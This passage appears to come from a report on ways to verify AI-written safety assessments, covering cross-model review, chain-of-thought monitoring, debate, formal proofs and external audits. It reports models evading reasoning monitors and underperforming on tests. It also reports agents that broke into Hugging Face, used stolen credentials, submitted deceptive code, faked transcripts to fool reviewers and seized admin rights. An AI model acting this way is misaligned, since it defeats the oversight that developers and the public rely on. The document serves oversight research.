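Using a second model from another company is an obvious way to reduce shared mistakes, but that model also has to be good at finding errors. In the comparison by Zubeldia and colleagues, one reviewer found 11.9% of the errors, so it could have added at most 11.9 percentage points to another reviewer's total. Their own system, which combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with specialised tools, found significantly more errors than the best single model in astrophysics but did no better than GPT-5.5 alone in machine learning.

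Planted faults can help a developer choose a second system. Suppose the first system misses 6 of 60 planted faults. A second system that finds five of those six is very useful, while one that finds only one of them adds little, whatever its overall score. Six is too few for a precise estimate, so the team would need to plant more faults or reuse old ones. But planting faults avoids having to estimate correlated errors from natural failures, which are scarce.

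In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tried something similar, each running some of its strongest alignment evaluations on the other's leading public models. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's findings had helped it learn about limitations in its own models. But those models were already on sale, and a company may not want to send a rival the transcripts of an unreleased one. It could instead review them with an open model run on its own machines, though the open model may be a weaker reviewer.

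A team can also use an older model to check the work. People have used it for longer, so they know more about its faults, and it may be less able to deceive them. But it is more likely to miss things, as the 25% error rate of Opus 4.7 suggests, and it may share the new model's blind spots if it comes from the same family. An older model from another company avoids some of that overlap, though a team should still measure its recall before relying on it.

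Agreement between two capable, unrelated models is decent evidence against a careless mistake or a quirk of one model family. It is weaker evidence against a mistake that all current models tend to make, and no evidence about something missing from the transcripts.

### Measuring what happens

Human uplift trials can answer some questions, such as whether AI helps novices make a virus in a laboratory, without relying on any model's assessment.

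Hong and colleagues ran a study with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The volunteers worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks were modelled on the steps needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless stand-in. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the best models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with safety classifiers switched off.

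Instruments counted living cells, sequenced DNA and measured how much virus each person produced. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The researchers lowered one success threshold after the trial ended but before they learned who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen it to favour either result.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%), a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Before the trial, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The models did well on written biology tests, so an analysis based on those tests alone would probably have overestimated how much the models helped.

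The trial can't rule out that AI helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of people without it. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

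Outcome trials are much slower than the other checks. The volunteers spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory, and the newest Claude model they used was Opus 4.1. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 by the time the results appeared in February 2026. A trial also tests only what it was designed to test, and no comparable trial could safely show whether a model has a hidden goal.

### If there is only one week

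Suppose five people have a week, or 200 hours between them, to check an AI-written assessment before a release. One reasonable plan, in order of priority, would be:

| Priority | Task | Hours | A result that should delay the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lock the records and rerun the few results that matter most to the decision | 20 | An important result doesn't reproduce |
| 2 | Read about 1,200 transcripts | 100 | A serious incident is missing from the AI report |
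| 3 | Plant faults and measure the AI reviewer's recall | 50 | The reviewer misses many serious faults |
| 4 | Give the same material to a capable, unrelated model | 30 | It finds a serious fault that people can confirm |
| 5 | Run an outcome trial | None | There is no time to run one |

Locking the records comes first because the other checks are worth little if someone can alter the evidence. Human reading gets half the time because it made the biggest difference in the saboteur study, and because people can act on a bad transcript at once. About half of this reading should cover the transcripts with the worst scores, and the rest should cover transcripts chosen by simple rules or at random.

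Planting faults is a higher priority than asking a second model because the team needs to know how far it can trust a clean report from any AI reviewer. If the developer already has a tested set of faults from an earlier release, the work might take a day, and the team could spend the time saved on reading. But the team shouldn't reuse faults that the reviewer could have seen in training.

The team can't run a laboratory trial in a week, but it can check whether an earlier trial tested a model of similar ability. If none did, the developer can start a trial for the next release. Until it has the results, it can keep the safeguards it would need if the model did help.

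## Making the system show its grounds: reasoning traces, critique, debate and formal proof

An AI system's analysis is easier to check if the system also has to show its grounds, by writing out its reasoning, answering a critic, or supplying a proof that a simple program can check. A proof gives by far the strongest guarantee, but few questions about a model's safety can be answered with one. Written reasoning guarantees very little, though a system can produce it for almost any question.

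### Reading the model's notes

Most current models write working notes, called a *chain of thought* or reasoning trace, before they answer. Developers monitor these notes because a model's intentions sometimes appear in them. OpenAI tested the practice in 13 evaluations across 24 environments and found that monitoring a model's reasoning worked far better than monitoring its outputs alone.

The notes are *faithful* if they reflect the computation that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a question to an answer, one that passes through the notes and one that bypasses them. In faithful reasoning, the information that matters takes the first route. If the model can also use the second, the reasoning is unfaithful and the notes may be only a plausible explanation.

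Researchers test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by removing or altering that reasoning. According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), the usual tests include asking for an answer without any reasoning, inserting a mistake, and replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning it wrote. *Position* (2026) describes changing whatever the reasoning calls decisive, a test that would suit a safety assessment better. Suppose an AI system writes that it cleared a model because no transcript showed deception. Someone could add a plainly deceptive transcript and ask again. If the system still clears the model, either it gave a false reason or it didn't read the transcript.

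Models often fail tests of this kind. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which models used a hint from the prompt without mentioning it, and another in which they kept writing long after settling on an answer. It also cites evidence that notes tend to be faithful when the model needs them to do the task well. Monitoring should therefore work better against complicated schemes than simple ones. A model would probably have to write down some of its plan to rig an evaluation by changing forty files, but it could leave one finding out of a summary without writing anything about the omission.

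This protection may be weakening. OpenAI had earlier found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, which was a reason to trust what they wrote there. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, including when it underperformed on tests.

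OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra seems better behaved than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the flagging relied partly on the notes, some of that drop could come from less revealing notes. OpenAI later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. OpenAI also wants auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts expect other companies to extend Astra's architecture until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all.

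Incriminating reasoning traces are good evidence that a model misbehaved, but finding nothing incriminating in them is weak evidence that it behaved well, especially if the model can control what it writes.

### Looking inside the model

*Interpretability* is the study of a model's internal representations, the patterns of numerical activity inside the network. It can provide separate evidence because the model doesn't produce these patterns for a reader. For example, when Anthropic decoded Opus 4.8's internal activity, the results suggested more reasoning about exploiting graders than the visible text did.

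*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) directly compares a model's written reasoning with its internal states. The method translates those states into representative words, layer by layer, at successive points in the written reasoning. On a set of algebra questions, unfaithful reasoning showed up in how content moved through the network, so reading a single layer could miss it.

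A model would have to control its internal activity as well as its notes to hide something from both checks. But researchers still have to establish what an internal pattern means, and they can do this reliably only where they already know the answer, as they do for algebra questions but rarely for hidden goals. If the internal evidence looks worse than the notes, the developer has good reason to investigate but hasn't yet shown that anything is wrong.

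### Asking for objections

In a *critique*, another AI system points out a specific fault, which a person can then check. This is easier to use than notes or internal activity, where the reader has to find the problem. AI-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critiques sometimes describe problems that don't exist.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. The stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and the weaker one judged whether it was right. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of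 the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions, and in a safety assessment accepting a wrong solution is more dangerous than rejecting a right one.

The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both problems before relying on a critic. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single independent critique gave most of the benefit at lower cost, and that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

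### A debate about what a model can't do

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to compete in a debate before a human judge, taking turns to make short statements. The proposal rests on the claim that, in such a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

Take the claim that a new model cannot break into a certain test network without human help. The developer has run 200 one-hour attempts, and all failed. One AI system, Alice, defends the claim, and another, Bob, attacks it.

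Alice argues that the failures are conclusive because every attempt gave the model a fair chance. Bob has to pick the weakest point in her argument, and he objects that the harness ended each session before the model could finish. Alice replies that lack of time wasn't the obstacle, since the model made no progress in at least the last twenty minutes of every session. One exception in the 200 session records would refute this claim. Bob names session 143, where he says the model obtained a new password in the 58th minute, and the judge checks that part of the record.

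If the password is there, Bob wins, and the judge has needed only a few minutes to settle a dispute about 200 hours of sessions. Bob has shown that these tests don't support the claim that the model can't break into the network, but not that it can. The developer should run longer tests. Bob could have proved more by finding instructions that let the model succeed, because anyone could then repeat the attempt.

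If the password isn't there, Alice wins. The judge then knows only that Bob didn't offer a better objection, so the value of Alice's win depends on how capable Bob is and how hard he tried. Both outcomes also depend on the transcripts being genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that debate works only if the evidence a debater reveals can't be a lie.

They supported their proposal with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory a computer needs to solve a problem. Their judge is a program that works fairly quickly but can't solve hard problems alone. If a single AI system gives it an answer and some evidence, it can settle questions in the class NP, whose answers are easy to check once someone has found them. If two systems debate perfectly, it can settle any question in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer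 can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A claim *q* is true if

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

Alice has an opening statement *x*₀ after which she can answer whatever Bob replies, and so on until the judge *H* accepts.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion). She must also say how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. She then splits that half the same way. After 40 rounds, only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

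The judge in a debate may need to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater, Alice, writes out every step of a calculation, and the other, Bob, points to one step he thinks is wrong. The judge reads only Bob's pointer, that step and its two inputs. For a calculation with *s* steps, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion steps.

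Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the error if there is one. Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments "analogies only" and expected experiments to show whether debate works with people.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* reported that when people played the debaters, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters might know that the conclusion was wrong, but neither could say where the argument failed. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

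Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number that mathematicians know isn't prime, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has prime factors picks a number X, then claims that there are none below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't be sure which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a real debate, because a judge could learn to distrust such arguments. The dishonest arguments their debaters built about physics questions were much harder to tell from honest ones.

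In a safety assessment, Alice might defend a model with a 1,000-step argument in which every step has to hold but one is false. If Bob can't find the false step, a judge who checks 50 steps at random has only a 5% chance of finding it. Alice usually can't solve this by writing out the whole argument in simple terms. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument short enough for an AI system to check may become impossibly long in a form that people can judge.

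Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, deal with this by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still divides her argument into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability instead of having to find the flaw. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If she has hidden an error where neither of them can find it, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

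Under these rules, an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice without needing much more computing power than she has. An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is *stable*, meaning small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. Suppose her conclusion needs 100 independent claims to be true. If each is 99.9% likely, the probability that they all hold is about 90%. If each is 99% likely, that probability is about 37%. People can't estimate probabilities that finely, so the protocol would reject her argument even if every claim were true.

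For a release decision, wrongly rejecting an argument is usually safer than wrongly accepting one. The condition also gives developers a practical reason to prefer a few separate tests, each of which would probably expose a dangerous ability if there were one, to one long chain of inferences. The guarantee is mathematical and applies only to problems that fit its assumptions. An earlier version of the proof had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors found and fixed.

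### How well judges do

In their 2018 experiment, Irving and colleagues had two AI systems argue about handwritten digits by revealing a few pixels to a simple image classifier. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. In later experiments with text, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. A safety reviewer is somewhere between these two cases, because they can open any transcript but don't have time to read them all.

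*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people answered questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The researchers recorded what participants believed beforehand, as in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about Covid-19. They arranged for about half to start with a mistaken general belief. Each participant chose between two statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In debates, two copies of the model defended opposite statements. In the comparison condition, a single adviser defended one statement, which could be false.

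| Judge | Procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B (a small open model) | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

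Debate helped people correct themselves, but they still chose the wrong one of two answers 42% of the time. The nine-point gap in final accuracy between debate and a single adviser could be due to chance, since each experiment had only about a hundred people. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were more reliable, with 75% correct, but they made up only about 28% of the total.

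The results for AI judges are a warning to developers that want to automate the whole process, and adding more copies of a judge doesn't seem to fix the problem. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges that held a correct minority view gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those that held an incorrect one gave it up 8.6% of the time. In panels with a mix of models and personas, the pattern reversed, with correct views given up 11.1% of the time and incorrect ones 27.8%.

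Those debaters had no special training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed about as reliable as before. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when trained on the correct answers.

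The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words solved this but stopped the critic from making more detailed points. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

Debate is most useful for safety claims when the argument can end with evidence the judge can check, such as a transcript or a test that someone can rerun. Many disputes about capability end this way, and a dispute about hidden goals may too if one debater has found a transcript in which the model pursues such a goal. Without that transcript, the judge has no record to check.

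### Proofs that a program can check

A *formal proof* is written in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. In Lean, a widely used system for writing such proofs, a small program checks each proof by the same rules, whoever wrote it. People can therefore rely on a checked proof without trusting its author, even if the author is an AI system trying to mislead them.

OpenAI demonstrated this in August, when it published Astra's solutions to ten long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying that the model also wrote the formal versions itself. This would be a weakness in a safety analysis, but it hardly matters here because the proof checker would reject a faulty step. Quartz (2026) reports that none of the ten proofs contained a "sorry", Lean's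 placeholder for an unproved step.

On 6 October, OpenAI released a much larger and less uniform collection. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, an internal model attempted about 4,000 problems, and the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Many have Lean proofs, but OpenAI says some of the others could contain errors.

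The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 more. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version. For the rest, readers need an expert who can follow the argument, and such an expert may be hard to find. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A Lean proof can be just as hard to read, but a computer can check it for readers who can't follow it.

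The checker confirms only the statement in the file. People must still judge whether that statement means what the paper's title suggests and whether its assumptions are reasonable. The checker also doesn't confirm the developer's account of how the model found the proof. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until people can use the model and replicate the results. A valid proof shows what OpenAI's staff, computers and model achieved together, but assessing the model's capability also requires knowing how much of this it could do alone.

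### Which safety claims have a formal statement

There is no agreed formal statement of "this model is safe". Such a statement would need exact definitions of the model, the situations it could be used in and the outcomes that count as harm. The model is the easiest of these to define, because it is a fixed calculation on a long list of numbers. The situations include every user, tool and computer the model might encounter. Harm depends on context, since the same command can repair one company's server and wreck another's. People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and no proof can settle that disagreement.

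The claim "This model cannot do task X" is easier to define if a program can recognise success at X. But the claim covers every possible prompt, and allowing different tools or further training would widen it further. A vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts that are only 100 fragments long. Testers can't try them all, so a proof would need some general fact about the model that rules out success on every prompt.

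Narrower claims about the assessment itself are much more promising:

| Subject | A claim that someone could state formally | What a proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The scoring program counts every attempt exactly once | Whether the test measures the right ability |
| Access | Under the written permission rules, the analysing system's account can never change a stored transcript | Whether the real machine follows those rules |
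| Records | Today's log contains every entry from last week's log, unchanged | Whether the log recorded everything that happened |

These claims protect the evidence that other methods need. For instance, the judge in the debate about the test network needs to know that nobody has edited session 143. The claims don't establish that a model is safe.

Even so, a proof about what a model can access is only as reliable as its description of the machine. The early snapshot of Opus 4.8 gained root permissions through a git setting, which a valid proof about the permission rules alone would not have covered.

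## Checks from outside the company: auditors, resident evaluators and law

The developer owns the machine that a formal proof describes and keeps the transcripts that most other checks need. An outsider has no product to release, may bring an analysing system from a different company, and may have a contractual or legal right to demand records that the developer would rather withhold. An outsider can have one of these advantages without the others. When METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, it was independent of OpenAI, but OpenAI's own model did most of the reading, and METR could only request data, not demand it.

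Outsiders can also learn more when they have more access. Anyone can read a published report, but outsiders need permission to use the model before they can test it, and they need the developer's logs to inspect the raw evidence. An evaluator who works inside the company can watch staff make the choices that shape an assessment, such as what to ask the AI system doing the analysis.

### Reading reports and testing models

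Outside reviewers can make some useful criticisms from a public report alone. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. The company argued that, to cause such harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. Tests on stand-in tasks suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

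The reviewers responded to the claim about stealth by citing two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, only access to an important system whose ordinary controls failed. The reviewers also couldn't tell what Google DeepMind counted as severe harm, whether it had used the safety case to decide on a release, or whether "internal deployment" might include all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Their list of ways a model could weaken the company's defences included staff relying on AI too much, which can happen even if the model isn't misaligned.

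These are serious objections, and the reviewers needed little from Google DeepMind to make them. But the work took six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. A three-month review that started when Anthropic released Opus 4.8, on 28 May, would have ended on 28 August. By then, Anthropic had released Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and it released Fable 5.1 four days later. The same six people could have finished in about three weeks working full time, so paying reviewers for their time could remove some of the delay.

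METR has had access to more material. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts and published an internal review alongside METR's. METR (2026) then read an unredacted version of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It reviewed the 11 February version and a revision received on 3 March, and said it expected Anthropic to change the public report to match the revision. The AI-research section of Anthropic's first Risk Report went through the same process. After taking the expected changes into account, METR still found in its updated review that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion.

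An outside reviewer can apparently get a company to rewrite its case, but it is harder to get the company to wait for the review. METR published its review of the Opus 4.6 report on 12 March, after the model's release, and its review of the Risk Report on 8 May, a month after Anthropic announced the much more capable Mythos Preview.

Anthropic removes text from its public risk reports if it would help people misuse a model, or if it is commercially sensitive and the public would gain too little from seeing it. Under the rule in the April report on Mythos Preview, the internal Stress-Testing Team, other technical staff and some external reviewers can read the removed passages. Anthropic asks all of these reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. The rule is sensible because it lets people who didn't write the report object, although Anthropic presumably decides which outsiders see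 the text.

METR begins some of its reports with a statement about whether a company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that none of the four did, except where the report notes it. Readers can therefore learn whether the redacted evidence mattered to the conclusions, even though they can't see it.

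An outsider who tests the model gets evidence that the developer didn't produce. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5 provided such evidence, as did tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. But a few days of testing can't show whether an AI summary of the model's 1.5 million training transcripts was accurate, because checking that requires someone to look at the transcripts.

### Reading the logs

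OpenAI gave outsiders an unusual amount of raw evidence after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test called ExploitGym. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and reports that they could read only a little of the evidence themselves.

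They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had left one another on an improvised message board. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Assuming an average of two million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours per transcript and 65 working years for all of them.

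AI agents therefore did most of the reading. The investigators ran GPT-5.6 Sol in large teams, with some agents managing others, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could, but excerpts made little sense out of context, and the agents' reports were often hard to follow and buried the important findings.

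GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. It accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an internal OpenAI research model accounted for nearly all the rest. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they had to defer to the analysis agents "to a substantial extent". They noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have caught one.

The investigators did catch mistakes by their analysis agents. One missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. More worryingly, an analysis agent didn't make clear that a code submission was malicious and deceptive. During the attack, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit the code to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first account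 might have been too harsh, because the attacker had approval from the message board, whose only members were other agents.

This resembles the shared blind spot that developers have to worry about when one Claude model judges another. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that either analysis agent had deliberately played down the deception. They thought GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, which could have made their picture of the whole incident too charitable.

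Even so, the investigation established that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how their test's scoring worked. This corrected the usual explanation, which Freedman and Hadfield had given, that the models broke in to get the answers. The agents had already found a way to generate the codes they needed to pass, but believed that an AI would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the codes.

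The investigators also tested whether the logs were complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. An auditor can use this method whenever two systems have recorded the same events separately. The test was worth doing here because OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected with keywords related to the break-in. OpenAI provided a much broader set for the third visit, after the investigators had pointed out the limits of the first set.

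The investigators found it harder to establish whether the logs were genuine. The agents expected an AI to read their transcripts, so they worked hard on ways to falsify them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained command outputs that an agent had faked. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but their automated search missed some known cases, and a successful fake might leave no trace. METR has since argued in its *Updates* that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as their most critical security systems.

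According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation of an incident needs the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. Wijk and colleagues spoke with nine researchers and eventually got most of the transcripts. But they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the attack. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing that model too.

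OpenAI also set the investigation's scope. The agreement covered seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added, and the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident was part of a pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in a way that mattered, but the date limit kept them from examining the days when altering them would have been easiest.

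### Working inside the company

An evaluator who is at the company before the report is written can see tests that staff abandoned and read the instructions they gave an AI system before it produced a reassuring analysis. Even short stays have been useful. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, where a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee also found vulnerabilities.

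METR's longer stay at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, tested the claim that AI hadn't yet doubled the company's pace of progress. Anthropic made this claim in its August Risk Report, and a doubling would cross its threshold for automated AI research. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* how the company invited METR to examine the claim. METR had access to staff, test results for unreleased models, and data on training and computing power.

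In its answer, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says this estimate was higher than the 1.7 times in Anthropic's latest system card because METR had included models that the company hadn't released. An outsider who tested only public models would have missed part of the change.

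METR also gave staff polls less weight than Anthropic did. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic had relied much more on a survey of 16 employees in its decision about Opus 4.6.

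Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold is still debatable. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report and thought it looked as though the company already had. METR's central estimate is right at the threshold, which a reader of the August report alone wouldn't have expected. But the estimate is for October and its range starts well below a doubling, so it doesn't prove the August claim was false.

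Readers can't check METR's reasoning either, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. In a reply reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. His second reason is fair, since faster competitors would increase the risk METR was studying. The public is still better off than with Anthropic's word alone, because METR saw the evidence and has no model to sell. But outsiders can't verify the analysis themselves and now have to defer to METR.

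Anthropic has promised to make this kind of access more regular. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to hosting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. McCandlish said METR's stay was separate from this plan but illustrated it well.

The pledges will be more useful if someone other than the developer chooses the evaluators, and if the evaluators can publish an unwelcome conclusion without the developer's permission. The evaluators should also be able to see the analysing system's prompts and working notes, or they will be reading the same summaries as the executives. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could help choose the evaluators. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the trust has the authority to request an outside review of the August report but hadn't done so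 when he wrote.

### How sure an auditor can be

These arrangements differ so much that "independently audited" could mean very different things. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors mostly take the company's word at the lowest level, while at the highest they assume the company may be trying to deceive them.

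| Level | Length and rough cost | Example of what an auditor could conclude | What an auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The company's own capability tests gave the same results again, and staff followed the release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
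| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company has kept to agreed limits on training, even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January, they considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in practice, and thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. The costs are very uncertain but not large for these companies. The credit that OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators would have paid for an entire AAL-1 audit.

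The paper's best argument is that auditors should examine the company as a whole. An audit of a well-behaved public model may be accurate and still mislead people if the company uses a riskier model internally. The audit may also go out of date within days, because a new tool or a looser filter can change what the same model does. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out or promote such assessments, which makes their enthusiasm unsurprising but doesn't weaken the argument.

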